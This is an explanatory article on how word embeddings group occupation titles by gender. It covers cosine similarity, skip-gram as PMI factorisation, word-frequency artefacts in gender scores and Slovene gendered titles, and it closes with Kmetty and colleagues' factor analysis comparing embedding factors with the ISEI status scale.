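# Gender-typed occupation words in word embeddings, and why gender can appear as a factor separate from prestige

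## Background on word vectors and occupational prestige

A word embedding represents each word in a vocabulary as a vector, or list of numbers. A computer learns these numbers from the contexts in which the word appears in a large body of text. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors, so comparing two vectors measures how alike the words are. Occupation words suit this kind of comparison well because sociologists have ranked occupations by other means for decades and can compare the vectors with those rankings.

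Kmetty, Koltai and Rudas made that comparison for about 200 English occupation words in *The presence of occupational structure in online texts based on word embedding* (2020; journal version November 2021). They used factor analysis, which infers a few hidden dimensions (factors) from a table of similarities. They gave the analysis no labels for gender, pay or status. When they asked for four factors, the words most strongly associated with the fourth were receptionist, waitress, babysitter, manicurist and hairdresser, and they interpreted this factor as a gender dimension. Only one of those five titles, waitress, indicates the worker's sex, and the standard rankings of occupations have no gender dimension.

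In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, the Google paper that made word vectors popular, Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) expected the vectors to improve machine translation, search and question answering. Any system built on the vectors starts with their groupings of words, which is an obvious worry in recruitment. *Schizophrenia more employable than depression?*, a study of how a language model rates the employability of people with various diagnoses, cites research, mostly about gender and ethnicity, on the harm that biased occupation vectors could do when software helps to allocate jobs. Labour-market researchers still train such vectors. Colombo et al. (2026) built more than 3,000 embedding models from 4.5 million online job advertisements from 28 European countries, and found that the choice of model changes which skills appear to go with an occupation.

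Social scientists treat word vectors as evidence about culture, since people who write web pages are not answering a questionnaire or trying to please an interviewer. *Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases* reports that the vectors for nurse, librarian and housekeeper lean female, while those for carpenter, mechanic and engineer lean male. Researchers have kept using word vectors since chatbots arrived. *Artificial Intelligence Is Stereotypically Linked More with Socially Dominant Groups*, published in 2025, used them alongside the much larger model GPT-4o.

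### From text to vectors

Kmetty and colleagues illustrate the idea with sentences such as "Last night the senator went to the theatre" and "This evening the typist wanted to go bowling". A program records the words within a window of, say, four words on either side of a central word, then moves the window along by one word and repeats the process to the end of the corpus. A four-word window centred on *senator* reaches *theatre*, and one centred on *typist* reaches *bowling*. A single sentence has almost no effect, but the corpus behind their main set of vectors, a crawl of English-language web pages, held 600 billion words and punctuation marks.

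Word2vec, the method of Mikolov and colleagues, learns word vectors by predicting words that appear together within a window of text. Each word starts with a vector of arbitrary numbers, which training gradually adjusts to improve the predictions. In one version, the model predicts the middle word from the four words before it and the four after. In the other, called skip-gram, it predicts the neighbours from the middle word, up to ten on each side. Skip-gram chooses the window's width at random for each word, so training uses close neighbours more often than distant ones.

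After training, researchers keep only the vectors, typically 300 numbers per word. The individual numbers have no readable meaning, and the useful information is in the words' positions relative to each other. Two words that call for the same guesses end up with similar vectors even if they never appear in the same sentence, so *receptionist* and *manicurist* can have similar vectors although few texts mention both.

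Three methods recur in this literature:

- word2vec learns from one window at a time, by prediction.
- GloVe first counts how often each pair of words occurs together across the whole corpus, then fits the vectors to those counts.
- fastText trains much as skip-gram does, but it assembles each word's vector from vectors for pieces of its spelling.

*Enriching Word Vectors with Subword Information* (Bojanowski, Grave and colleagues, 2016) proposed spelling pieces so that a model could handle rare words and words absent from its training text. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of *where*, whose three-character pieces include *whe*, *her* and *ere*, plus two that contain a mark for the beginning or end of the word. The full model adds up the vectors for all pieces of three to six characters and for the whole word. *Barmaid* and *housemaid* share the piece *maid*,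 and *waitress* and *stewardess* share *ess*, so spelling alone could make the vectors for female-marked occupation titles more similar. Kmetty and colleagues used three sets of fastText vectors, two of which, including the main one, did not use spelling pieces.

All three methods produce static embeddings, with one fixed vector per word. *Secretary*, for example, has a single vector that mixes the office assistant and the cabinet member, and the mix depends on the corpus. Language models such as BERT compute contextual embeddings, which give a word a new vector in each sentence. Kmetty and colleagues preferred static vectors because they wanted an occupation's general position rather than its shifts between sentences.

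### Cosine similarity

The usual measure of how alike two words are is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. For vectors **u** and **v**,

$$\cos(\mathbf{u},\mathbf{v})=\frac{\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\lVert\mathbf{u}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert}=\frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products, and the bottom divides out their lengths. The result ranges from −1 for vectors in opposite directions to 1 for vectors in the same direction, with 0 for vectors at right angles.

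In an invented example with only two entries per word, *receptionist* is (4, 3), *waitress* is (3, 4) and *welder* is (4, −3). Each vector has length 5, because 4² + 3² = 25. For *receptionist* and *waitress*, the products of matching entries add up to 12 + 12 = 24, so the cosine is 24/(5 × 5) = 0.96. For *receptionist* and *welder*, they add up to 16 − 9 = 7, so the cosine is 7/(5 × 5) = 0.28. Doubling *waitress* to (6, 8) moves it farther from *receptionist*, but their cosine is still 48/(5 × 10) = 0.96. Cosine is preferable to ordinary distance because a vector's length depends heavily on how often the word occurs, and a common occupation word should not look different from a rare one just because it occurs more often.

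Real values are less extreme. In the web-crawl vectors, Kmetty and colleagues found cosines of 0.61 for *doctor* and *cardiologist*, 0.62 for *sociologist* and *historian*, 0.48 for *shopkeeper* and *barmaid*, and 0.11 for *cardiologist* and *barmaid*. Every pair of occupations had a cosine above zero, as expected for words that all name jobs. As the sample sentences suggest, *theatre* is closer to *senator* (0.21) than to *typist* (0.12), while *bowling* is closer to *typist* (0.16) than to *senator* (0.05). These differences are small, and one pair of them would not be convincing on its own. But cosines often agree with people's ratings of how similar two words are, according to the review of earlier work in *Schizophrenia more employable than depression?*.

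Cosine similarity measures how close two job titles are, but not why. Two titles may be close because they are synonyms, because the jobs share a workplace, because the same sort of person holds them, or because of some combination of these. Factor analysis is one way to try to separate these reasons.

### How sociologists rank occupations

Occupational prestige is an occupation's social standing. *Upgrading or Polarizing?*, a study of the changing prestige hierarchy in Sweden, notes that earlier scholars have described it as a function of income, education, skills and power. Researchers measure an occupation's standing in several ways, using quite different data.

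The most direct way to measure occupational prestige is to survey people and average their ratings of each occupation. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* uses one such data set, drawn from the 2012 General Social Survey in the United States, to test language models. Its ratings run from 1 for low prestige to 9 for high. In 1977 the sociologist Donald Treiman pooled prestige studies from 55 countries and derived scores for more than 500 titles, which became the Standard International Occupational Prestige Scale (SIOPS). The scale's ordering has proved stable between countries and over time.

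The International Socio-Economic Index (ISEI), by Harry Ganzeboom and Treiman, scores an occupation by the education and average income of the people who work in it, rather than by opinions about it. *Maid* scores 14.21, *receptionist* 39.02, and *professor* 85.41. Kmetty and colleagues use this index as their benchmark.

The Cambridge scale uses marriages to place two occupations close together if their members tend to marry each other or to marry into the same third occupations, on the assumption that people mostly marry within their own social circle. Tak Wing Chan and John Goldthorpe later did something similar with close friendships. Kmetty and colleagues point out that this kind of scale is the most similar to an embedding among the established scales, because both infer an occupation's position from its ties, whether those are social ties or ties between words.

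None of these scales has a term for gender. Each ranks occupations from low to high, using ratings of standing, schooling and income, or choice of partner. A marriage table does record who is the husband and who is the wife, but the resulting score is still only a position in the ranking. The ISEI therefore does not distinguish *hairdresser* from *barber* (both 31.08), or *waiter*, *waitress*, *barman* and *barmaid* from one another (all 25.04). This is sensible for a ranking, since the occupations in each group do not differ in rank.

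Gender can still affect the scores indirectly. If jobs that women mostly do pay less than others with the same schooling, they will score lower on the income part of the ISEI.

Word vectors retain much information about occupations that ISEI status scores leave out, so occupations with the same score can have similar or quite different vectors. *Anatomist* and *ornithologist* share an ISEI score, as do *barman* and *bartender*, but the cosine similarity between the vectors is 0.49 for the first pair and 0.81 for the second.

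### Marked titles, typed occupations and female share

An occupation can be "female" in more than one sense, and the senses come apart in practice.

A gender-marked title indicates gender through its form or its definition. The list that Kmetty and colleagues drew up includes *waitress*, *barmaid*, *stewardess*, *policewoman* and *congresswoman*, as well as *barman*, *fireman* and *postman*. English has relatively few such titles, while German marks the female form of most occupations with a suffix, as in *Lehrerin*, the female form of *Lehrer* (teacher).

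A gender-typed occupation is one that people associate with women or with men, whether or not its title specifies a gender. *Receptionist* is the standard example here. The word can refer to a man or a woman, but people strongly associate the job with women.

Female share is the percentage of an occupation's workers who are women. The U.S. figures come from the annual tables of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment status of the civilian noninstitutional population, 1955 to date*. The table below lists the 2025 averages alongside the ISEI scores that Kmetty and colleagues give, for the five words from the opening and three others.

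| Occupation word | Does the title state gender? | Official category | Female share, 2025 (%) | ISEI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| receptionist | no | Receptionists and information clerks | 89.6 | 39.02 |
| waitress | yes | Waiters and waitresses | 69.8 | 25.04 |
| babysitter | no | Childcare workers | 93.2 | 24.98 |
| manicurist | no | Manicurists and pedicurists | 85.2 | not printed |
| hairdresser | no | Hairdressers, hairstylists, and cosmetologists | 92.0 | 31.08 |
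| barber | no | Barbers | 17.7 | 31.08 |
| carpenter | no | Carpenters | 3.1 | 26.62 |
| lawyer | no | Lawyers | 42.9 | 86.72 |

Women made up about 47 percent of all employed people that year. The female share is close to that average for lawyers, far above it for the first five occupations, and far below it for carpenters. Hairdressers and barbers have the same ISEI score, but their female shares differ by more than 70 percentage points.

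*Waitress* is the only one of the five titles that states gender, and it belongs to the category with the lowest female share. The official figure covers waiters and waitresses together because they do the same job. A count of waitresses alone would be uninformative, since it would be 100 percent women by definition. *Barmaid* also names a woman, but only 57.2 percent of American bartenders are women. A vector for *waitress* or *barmaid* can therefore pick up gender from the word's meaning, through the pronouns and names used with it. For *receptionist* or *hairdresser*, the gender signal has to come from somewhere else, whether from the women who do the job or from what writers assume about them.

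The shares and the vectors are only loosely matched. The shares are for the United States in 2025, averaged over eleven months because a government shutdown prevented the October survey. The web pages used to train the main set of vectors date from 2011 to 2017 and could come from any country. "Childcare workers" is also a broader group than babysitters. These mismatches probably don't affect the broad contrast between 90 percent and 3 percent, but differences of a few points between occupations in the table are too small to help interpret the vectors.

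## How occupation words come to group by gender

A program that learns a vector for *receptionist* must get any information about gender from the text, because it isn't given data on who does the job. For skip-gram, there is a precise account of how a word's neighbours determine its vector.

### From counts to vectors

The common version of skip-gram learns to distinguish real pairs of words from false ones. It gives every word two vectors, one for when the word is in the middle of a window and one for when it is a neighbour, or context. For each real pair of a word *w* and a context *c*, the program also draws *k* random words as false contexts. It then adjusts the vectors to raise the dot product **w**·**c**, the numerator of the cosine, for the real pair and lower it for the false ones.

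Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (2014), worked out where this process settles. Let #(*w*, *c*) be the number of times the pair occurs in the corpus, #(*w*) and #(*c*) the totals for each word, and |*D*| the number of all pairs. Real pairs push the dot product up #(*w*, *c*) times. The random draws happen to produce the same pair about *k* · #(*w*) · #(*c*) / |*D*| times, and each of these pushes it down. A push gets weaker as the prediction improves, and the two pressures balance when

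$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{c}=\log\frac{\#(w,c)\cdot|D|}{\#(w)\cdot\#(c)}-\log k$$

The first term on the right is the pair's pointwise mutual information (PMI), which language researchers already used to measure word association. It compares how often two words occur together to how often they would by chance. PMI is zero when the words occur together as often as chance predicts, and positive when they do so more often. The second term is the same for every pair.

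Skip-gram training therefore uses a few hundred numbers per word to approximate a table of PMI values, with a row for each word and a column for each context. The equation holds exactly only if the vectors are long enough to fit every cell independently, and in practice they are not. Levy and Goldberg's Wikipedia vocabulary had 189,533 words, so the table had about 36 billion cells. With *k* = 1, their trained vectors fell 31.4 percent short of the best possible score with 100 numbers per word, and 7.4 percent short with 1,000. Where the fit cannot be exact, training prioritizes frequent pairs.

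The equation relates a word to a context, but it also helps in comparing two words, such as *receptionist* and *hairdresser*. If two words have nearly the same PMI with every context, their vectors must give nearly the same dot products with all the context vectors, which happens most easily when the two vectors are nearly the same. Levy and Goldberg knew of no formal proof that skip-gram brings similar words together, so this step is an intuition that works well in practice. GloVe fits its dot products to a similar quantity, the logarithm of how often words occur together.

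### A worked example

Suppose a corpus yields 1,000,000 word–context pairs. Each of three occupation words appears in 1,000 of them, and each of five context words in 10,000. If words were paired at random, each occupation word would appear with each context word 1,000 × 10,000 / 1,000,000 = 10 times on average. The table gives invented counts, with the PMI in brackets. PMI here uses base-2 logarithms, so each doubling of the count above the chance level adds 1.

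| | appointment | customer | telephone | scissors | steel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| receptionist | 80 (3) | 40 (2) | 80 (3) | 10 (0) | 10 (0) |
| hairdresser | 80 (3) | 40 (2) | 10 (0) | 80 (3) | 10 (0) |
| welder | 10 (0) | 20 (1) | 10 (0) | 10 (0) | 80 (3) |

No window in this corpus contains both *receptionist* and *hairdresser*. Their rows still overlap at *appointment* and *customer*, where the products of the PMI values are 9 and 4. Each row has length √22, so their cosine is 13/22 = 0.59. *Receptionist* and *welder* overlap only at *customer*, and their cosine is 2/(√22 × √10) = 0.13.

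The absence of *receptionist* and *hairdresser* as a pair does little to reduce their similarity. Their entry in a table of co-occurrence counts would be zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. People who work with such tables directly usually replace negative values with 0, which treats the absence of a pair as uninformative. Levy and Goldberg explain this intuitively by noting that people easily associate Canada with snow, but would struggle to think of Canada and desert as an example of words that don't go together.

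A trained embedding also compresses the co-occurrence table. Context words with similar columns, such as *appointment* and *booking*, end up having much the same effect on an occupation's vector, so two occupations can become similar even if one appears near *appointment* and the other near *booking*.

None of the five context words refers to women or men. We can add a column for *she*, again with a chance level of 10. If *she* occurs 40 times near *receptionist*, 40 near *hairdresser* and 10 near *welder*, the new PMI values are 2, 2 and 0. The cosine for *receptionist* and *hairdresser* rises to 17/26 = 0.65, and the cosine for *receptionist* and *welder* falls to 0.12. With these made-up numbers, the pronoun strengthens a grouping that the subject matter had already produced. The proportions in real text could be quite different.

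### Marked forms, pronouns and subject matter

Gender can enter an occupation's vector through the form of the job title, nearby pronouns and names, or the subjects writers discuss alongside the occupation.

Titles marked as female, such as *waitress*, are the easiest to explain, because writers use *she*, *her* and women's names near them. Shared spelling can strengthen the grouping in models that use pieces of words, but some pieces are unreliable signs of gender, such as the *ess* in *waitress*, which also appears in *business* and *fitness*. The spelling of *receptionist* doesn't indicate gender, since *dentist* and *machinist* have the same ending.

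Pronouns and names can associate any occupation with a gender, whatever the form of its title. If writers use *she* after *receptionist* more often than after *welder*, the two words will have different co-occurrence counts with *she*. These patterns partly reflect the gender makeup of each occupation. In *Gender Stereotypes in Natural Language*, Charlesworth, Yang and colleagues (2021) trained vectors on seven collections of English containing more than 65 million words in total, from conversations with small children to novels and television scripts. For 82 occupation titles, they found a correlation of 0.53 between the title's association with male words and men's share of the job in the United States in 1998. *Gendered Cultural Discourse in Japan across the Prewar-Postwar Transition* (2025) reports a weaker correlation of 0.36 between women's share of an occupation and its female association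 in Japanese texts from 1900 to 1998.

Single words are much less reliable than these averages. *Nurse* was among the six most female titles in six of the seven collections, but most of the 82 titles had no statistically significant association with either gender. Charlesworth and colleagues ranked the titles from most male to most female, and *receptionist* (54th) and *hairdresser* (59th) came out less female than *farmer* and *dentist*. Their collections were tiny compared with a web crawl, which probably explains some of the odd placements. Still, a female-typed title may not have a strong, direct link to words for women.

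Subject matter can produce a gendered group even without a link to gendered words. Receptionists, hairdressers, manicurists and waitresses all deal with customers in person, and several of them take bookings. Texts about hairdressers and manicurists mention beauty treatments, and texts about babysitters mention children and bedtime. These contexts would bring the titles together even if every pronoun, first name and word like *woman* or *man* were deleted from the corpus. The group would be mostly women's jobs because women do most of the work in these fields. An analyst reading the list would see gender, although the similarities come from the kind of work. This is one reason gendered clusters can survive attempts to remove gender from the vectors.

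The word *barber* could help to separate these explanations. Barbers cut hair, take appointments and serve customers, but most American barbers are men. *Barber* should be in or near the group if subject matter creates it, but farther away, near other men's jobs, if pronouns and names do. The test is imperfect because writers may also discuss beards and haircuts in barbers' shops but colouring and styling in salons, and those differences are partly about the sex of the customers.

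Subject matter also affects the gender words. Lewis and Lupyan (2020), in *Gender stereotypes are reflected in the distributional structure of 25 languages*, point out that *woman* may occur in contexts similar to those of *home* and *family*, and *man* in contexts similar to those of *job* and *money*. *Babysitter* could then be near *woman* because both occur in texts about families, even if the two words never appear together.

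The width of the window should also matter, because wide windows pick up the topic of a passage and narrow ones pick up closer grammatical relations. In *Measuring Gender Bias in Word Embeddings across Domains*, Chaloner and Maldonado (2019) tested five stereotypes, such as the association of men with careers and women with family, in vectors from biomedical articles with windows of 2 and 30 words. All five were stronger with the wide window. This fits the idea that topics are associated with gender, but the evidence is weak because only one of the ten results was statistically significant and biomedical articles are an unusual place to look for stereotypes.

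The same study shows that words within a single topic can also differ in gender. Chaloner and Maldonado sorted Google News vectors into 3,000 clusters, treated each cluster as a topic, and listed the most male and most female words within it. In one food cluster, the male end had steaks, cheeseburgers and pizzas, and the female end had cupcakes, brownies and blueberry pie. The difference presumably comes from who eats or cooks these foods in the news stories.

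### A survey of two whole vocabularies

Caliskan, Ajay and colleagues (2022), in *Gender Bias in Word Embeddings*, scored every word in large vocabularies for gender and then looked at what the gendered words had in common. Most studies instead start with a stereotype and look for it in the vectors. They used two published sets of vectors, GloVe vectors from 840 billion words of web text collected up to 2014 and fastText vectors from 600 billion words collected up to 2017. The fastText set matches the main vectors of Kmetty and colleagues in source and size.

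Each word's effect size is its average cosine with eight female words (such as *she*, *woman* and *daughter*) minus its average cosine with eight male counterparts, divided by the spread of the sixteen cosines. An effect size of 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. The table shows the percentage of words that were closer to the male list.

| Most frequent words | GloVe (%) | fastText (%) |
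|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93 | 83 |
| 1,000 | 77 | 65 |
| 10,000 | 65 | 58 |
| 100,000 | 55 | 57 |

The imbalance is greatest among the most common words. Caliskan and colleagues interpret it as a masculine default in online English, in which men are the standard case.

They also compared parts of speech, and the counts only partly match their summary, which links men with verbs and women with adjectives and adverbs. Among the 10,000 most frequent words associated with each gender in GloVe, the female-associated words included more adjectives (857 against 495) and more adverbs (133 against 45), but also more verbs (769 against 594). In fastText, the male-associated words included more verbs (613 against 482) and slightly more adverbs. The noun counts in GloVe were almost identical, at 7,819 and 7,844. Since occupation titles are nouns, these differences probably have little to do with how the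 titles group.

Caliskan and colleagues took the 1,000 most frequent GloVe words with at least a medium female association and the 1,000 most frequent with at least a medium male association. They then sorted each set into eleven clusters of words with similar vectors.

- The female-associated clusters covered beauty and appearance, fashion, cooking, luxury and lifestyle, health and relationships, celebrities and modelling, women's names, advertising words, and words from the titles of web articles. The other two consisted of pornographic and obscene words.
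- The male-associated clusters covered big technology companies, cars, electronics, war and violence, religion, adventure and music, men's names, numbers and dates, and non-English words. Two more were about sports.

A few occupation words appear in these lists. *Nurse* and *therapist* are in the health and relationships cluster, with *babies*, *pregnancy*, *marriage*, *she* and *mother*. *Engineer* and *contractor* are with *circuit* and *motor*. *CEO*, *Mayor* and *Governor* are in the cluster of men's names, and *actress* and *singer* are in the cluster of women's names, as one would expect if writers often put these titles next to a person's name.

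The female-associated words thus split by subject, and several of the subjects match the occupations that Kmetty and colleagues found grouped together. *Makeup*, *hair* and *salon* relate to the work of hairdressers and manicurists, and *babies* and *parenting* to that of babysitters. Customer service has no cluster of its own, so the survey gives less support to that part of the explanation.

Caliskan and colleagues selected words for their gender association before clustering them, so the clusters cannot be used to tell whether gender would emerge from an unselected list. Shared page layout, as well as shared meaning, can evidently bring words together. Nearly all the clusters contain either mostly capitalised or mostly uncapitalised words, apparently because capitalised words are common in web page headings. Capitalised *Nurse*, for example, is in the cluster of article titles with *Teacher*,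 *Diet* and *Yoga*, and not with *nurse*.

### Apparent gender from word frequency

Word frequency may also help explain the high male percentages among common words. In the English Wikipedia, *he* occurs 11.8 million times and *she* 3.5 million times. Both the length and the direction of a word's vector carry some information about how common the word is, and cosine removes only the effect of length. A common word may therefore be closer to *he* than to *she* partly because it is common.

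Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* by putting all the words of the English Wikipedia, about 1.7 billion, in random order. Each word kept its frequency but lost its real neighbours, so no word in the shuffled text had any true association with women or men. They trained skip-gram and GloVe vectors on five shuffled versions and scored the words against the same sixteen gender words that Caliskan and colleagues used.

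Common words scored as male with both methods, and the effect was large for words that occurred more than about 10,000 times. With GloVe, rare words scored as female. A sound measure would have given all these words scores around zero. The vectors from the original, unshuffled Wikipedia had a broadly similar pattern.

A score based directly on PMI did better. It uses word counts rather than vectors to compare how likely a word is to occur near the female words with how likely it is to occur near the male ones. The score showed no clear dependence on frequency, although it leaned slightly male throughout. However, it counts only direct neighbours, so in a study of occupations it would miss a title that resembles those of other women's jobs but rarely appears near *she* or *her*.

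These results weaken the finding that 93 of the 100 most common words in GloVe lean male. Some of that figure may reflect how people write about men and women, but a similar slope can appear in shuffled text, which has no such content. *He* really is more frequent than *she* in the text, as Valentini and colleagues say, but one can measure that imbalance by counting. The themes of the clusters are harder to dismiss, because frequency alone would not put cooking words on one side and engineering words on the other.

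A companion study, *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* (Valentini, Sosa and colleagues, 2022), extended the test to fastText and to similarities between words in general. In all three methods, common words had higher cosines with each other than other words did, even after shuffling. The effect persisted in all 78 combinations of training settings tested.

They also left the text in order and deleted random sentences that contained *he*, until its frequency fell from about 12 million to 1 million, then to 100,000 and finally to 10,000. The frequency of *she* hardly changed. They scored about 4,400 words each time, and the three methods reacted differently:

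- In skip-gram, the scores of common words moved towards female as *he* became rarer, and the other words changed little.
- In fastText, words of every frequency moved towards female, until every group of words leaned that way on average.
- In GloVe, common words moved towards female and rare words towards male, which changed their order. With *he* rare enough, *war* and *battle* seemed more female than *hostess*, and *lioness* could seem more male than *wrestler*.

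A difference in gender score between a common job title and a rare one therefore needs to be checked against word frequency, especially in GloVe. The factor analysis by Kmetty and colleagues did not use *he* and *she*, so the imbalance between the pronouns could not distort it directly. But it did use cosines between job titles, which frequency can raise. Frequency seems unlikely to explain why the group includes *hairdresser*, *manicurist* and *babysitter* but leaves out men's jobs that are just as rare in print, though it could well affect how strongly each word belongs to the group.

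*The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* (2026) reports that abstract words lean more male than concrete ones in language models. Abstract words still leaned more male in 10 of 12 models after accounting for word frequency.

### When most titles have two forms

An English word embedding has one vector for *receptionist*, whoever holds the job. In Slovene, most occupations have a masculine and a feminine form, such as *sociolog* for a male sociologist and *sociologinja* for a female one, and each form has its own vector. Adjectives and past-tense verbs also change to match the gender of the noun, so the surrounding words indicate gender even for occupations that men and women hold in equal numbers.

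Supej, Plahuta and colleagues (2019), in *Gender, Language, and Society*, studied 45 pairs of female and male occupation words with word2vec vectors from about 15 gigabytes of Slovene text. They used analogies, such as subtracting the vector for *woman* from the vector for a female manager and adding the vector for *man*. If the two words for a manager differ in the same way as *woman* and *man*, the word nearest the result should be the one for a male manager.

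| Starting from | Correct partner came first (%) | Correct partner in the first ten (%) |
|---|---|---|
| feminine title | 71 | 96 |
| masculine title | 87 | 98 |

The grammatical pattern is therefore quite regular, with a few exceptions. Only two feminine titles did not have their masculine form among the first ten words: those for a female receptionist (*recepcionistka*) and a female front desk worker. For *tajnica*, a female secretary, the nearest male word was *šef*, "boss", and the masculine form of secretary appeared further down the list. A female secretary seems to be more closely associated in Slovene texts with the man she works for than with a man in the same job.

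Supej and colleagues also counted the words that recurred among the ten nearest. Words for high-status positions, such as lawyer, director and professor, appeared 50 times among the twenty most common male words, while similar words appeared 26 times on the female side. *Gospodinja*, which can mean a paid housekeeper or a housewife, was among the most common female words, although none of the 45 occupations involved housework.

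The study is small, and much of its interest comes from a few surprising words. Its occupations were managers, experts and officials, chosen mainly for the size of their gender pay gaps, so it has no hairdressers or waitresses. The similarity between the masculine and feminine forms of a title did not follow the gender make-up of the workforce in any simple way. The two forms were very similar for lawyer and for kindergarten teacher, a typical women's job, but not for notary. Ulčar, Supej and colleagues (2021) later extended the method to Croatian in *Slovene and Croatian word embeddings in terms of gender occupational analogies*.

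Gender groupings are harder to interpret when occupation titles are inflected for gender. *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts* (2026) explains that such titles carry both grammatical gender and social stereotypes, and that a procedure aimed at one can disturb the other. A factor analysis of Slovene titles might well produce a gender factor containing *sociologinja* ("female sociologist") and every other feminine form because of grammar alone.

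## The study in which gender appeared as a fourth factor

Kmetty and colleagues wanted to know whether online text contains the occupational hierarchy that sociologists measure by other means, and whether text could add anything to it. After settling on three factors, they added a fourth and a fifth to see whether either would reflect pay, and found a gender factor they had not been looking for.

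The numbers below come from the revised preprint of *The presence of occupational structure in online texts*, posted on 17 May 2021, one day after the journal *EPJ Data Science* received the manuscript. The preprint's abstract differs from the journal version's only slightly in wording. Kmetty (2020), *Szóbeágyazási vektortér modellek társadalomtudományi alkalmazása*, a Hungarian thesis on word vectors in social science, gives the same main results and adds some detail about what the researchers expected to find.

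### The words and the vectors

The international classification of occupations lists more than 7,000 titles, but only about 750 of them are single words. Kmetty and colleagues used ready-made vectors for single words, so they had to leave out titles such as *data scientist*. They went through the 750 by hand, dropped rare ones such as *chieftain*, and kept 234 that covered both high and low positions and many fields of work.

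The researchers tried to balance men's and women's occupations but judged that men's were still overrepresented. The printed list supports this. Nine titles end in *-man* and two in *-woman*, and by a rough count only about one title in ten names a job that people usually associate with women. School teaching appears only as *head-teacher*. There were therefore few words that could form a factor for women's work, mostly from personal service, care and office work.

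The study used three sets of vectors:

- **Common Crawl** is the web crawl of 600 billion words described earlier.
- **Wikinews** comes from 16 billion words, made up of the English Wikipedia as of 2017, a collection of web pages from 2007, and political and economic commentary.
- **Wikinews Subwords** comes from the same texts as Wikinews, but its training also used pieces of each word's spelling.

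Rare words have less stable vectors, so the researchers considered only the 200,000 most frequent words in each set. That left 204 of the 234 titles in Common Crawl and 207 in Wikinews, with 202 in both.

### Factoring a table of cosines

The 204 titles in Common Crawl form 20,706 pairs. Kmetty and colleagues calculated the cosine for every pair and ran a factor analysis on the resulting table. Factor analysis usually starts from correlations, for example between people's scores on different tests, but here they used the cosines instead.

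They used the minimum-residual method, which finds the loadings that reproduce the table with the smallest errors. They then applied a varimax rotation, which turns the factors so that each has some high loadings and many low ones. They also tried other methods and rotations and reported only small differences.

Because there were no test-takers or other cases behind the table, the analysis could produce only loadings, not factor scores. The researchers therefore compared a factor with the ISEI by correlating the occupational titles' loadings on that factor with their ISEI scores. Loadings on different factors can be substantially correlated, even after a varimax rotation. In the two-factor solution for Common Crawl, the correlations with the ISEI were 0.64 and 0.79. The squares of these numbers add up to 1.03, but they could not have exceeded 1 in total if the two sets of loadings had been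 uncorrelated. The two factors therefore share some information about status.

The researchers considered solutions with two to five factors. They wanted more than one, to see beyond the main dimension, and no more than five, to keep the results interpretable. They preferred three because that solution "looked the most promising". They based this partly on how well each solution fitted the cosines and partly on comparisons with outside measures such as the ISEI. The status scores did not affect the loadings, but they may have affected how many factors the researchers emphasized.

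The measure of fit was the root mean square residual, roughly the typical gap between a real cosine and the one the factors reproduce. It was 0.07 with two factors and 0.06 with three. Kmetty treats values below 0.10 as acceptable and values below 0.05 as good, so the three-factor solution is acceptable by his standard. It still misses fine distinctions, such as the difference between the cosine of *doctor* with *sociologist* (0.29) and with *historian* (0.25), which is smaller than the typical error.

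### Three factors of knowledge and power

In the two-factor solution, one factor leaned towards the media, with *commentator* and *editor* among its highest loadings. The other leaned towards science, with *historian*, *biologist* and *zoologist* among its highest. The table shows the three-factor solution for Common Crawl, with a few of the fifteen occupations that Kmetty and colleagues list at each end.

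| Factor | Their interpretation | Among the highest loadings | Among the lowest loadings | Correlation with ISEI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | institutional power and knowledge | chairperson, ecologist, professor, chancellor | plumber, carpenter, barber, maid | 0.71 |
| Second | knowledge and education | historian, biologist, writer, philosopher | courier, waiter, receptionist, waitress | 0.59 |
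| Third | power and organisational capacity | secretary, commissioner, treasurer, mayor | welder, weaver, dancer, animator | 0.45 |

The first factor blends the second and third. Of its fifteen highest titles, four (*ecologist*, *historian*, *biologist* and *sociologist*) are also among the fifteen highest on the second factor, and another four (*chairperson*, *chancellor*, *dean* and *commissioner*) on the third. The label "institutional power" describes a chancellor well but an ecologist rather poorly. The researchers chose the labels, including "gender" for the fourth factor, to summarize such lists.

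*Secretary* has the highest loading on the third factor, although the office job has an ISEI score of only 44.94. Neighbours such as *mayor*, *senator* and *governor* suggest that its vector mostly reflects secretaries of state and officers of organisations. Secretarial work is one of the most female-typed occupations, but this second meaning probably made *secretary* a poor candidate for a gender factor. *Clerk* and *constable* also load highly on the third factor despite middling ISEI scores, while *animator*, with an ISEI score of 79.74, is near the bottom. Such cases help explain why this factor has the weakest correlation with status.

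Kmetty and colleagues considered the third factor, organisational capacity, their main discovery. Sociologists already knew that power contributes to prestige, but as far as the researchers knew, the main literature on stratification had not discussed organisational capacity as a separate dimension. They connected it to Eliot Freidson's distinction between knowledge elites and administrative elites, and to a later version by Justin Waring that adds a corporate and a governance elite. They did not mention gender in their abstract or discussion.

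### How well the first factor matches occupational status

The researchers named the first of the three factors the Occupation Semantic Position Scale and compared it with the ISEI. In Common Crawl, the two scales put 75 percent of occupation pairs in the same order, whereas a random order would agree on about half. Many titles have identical ISEI scores, and the researchers do not explain in the preprint how they counted those ties. Kmetty reports very similar results with SIOPS, the scale based on prestige ratings.

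The other two sets of vectors gave similar results. In Wikinews, the first factor's correlation with the ISEI was again 0.71, and 74 percent of pairs were in the same order. In Wikinews Subwords, the figures were 0.78 and 77 percent. Spelling may account for some of that improvement. Many scientists' titles end in *-ologist* and have ISEI scores above 80, so their shared spelling would tend to group them near the top. One error supports this explanation, since astrologists ranked much higher in Wikinews Subwords than their ISEI score warrants.

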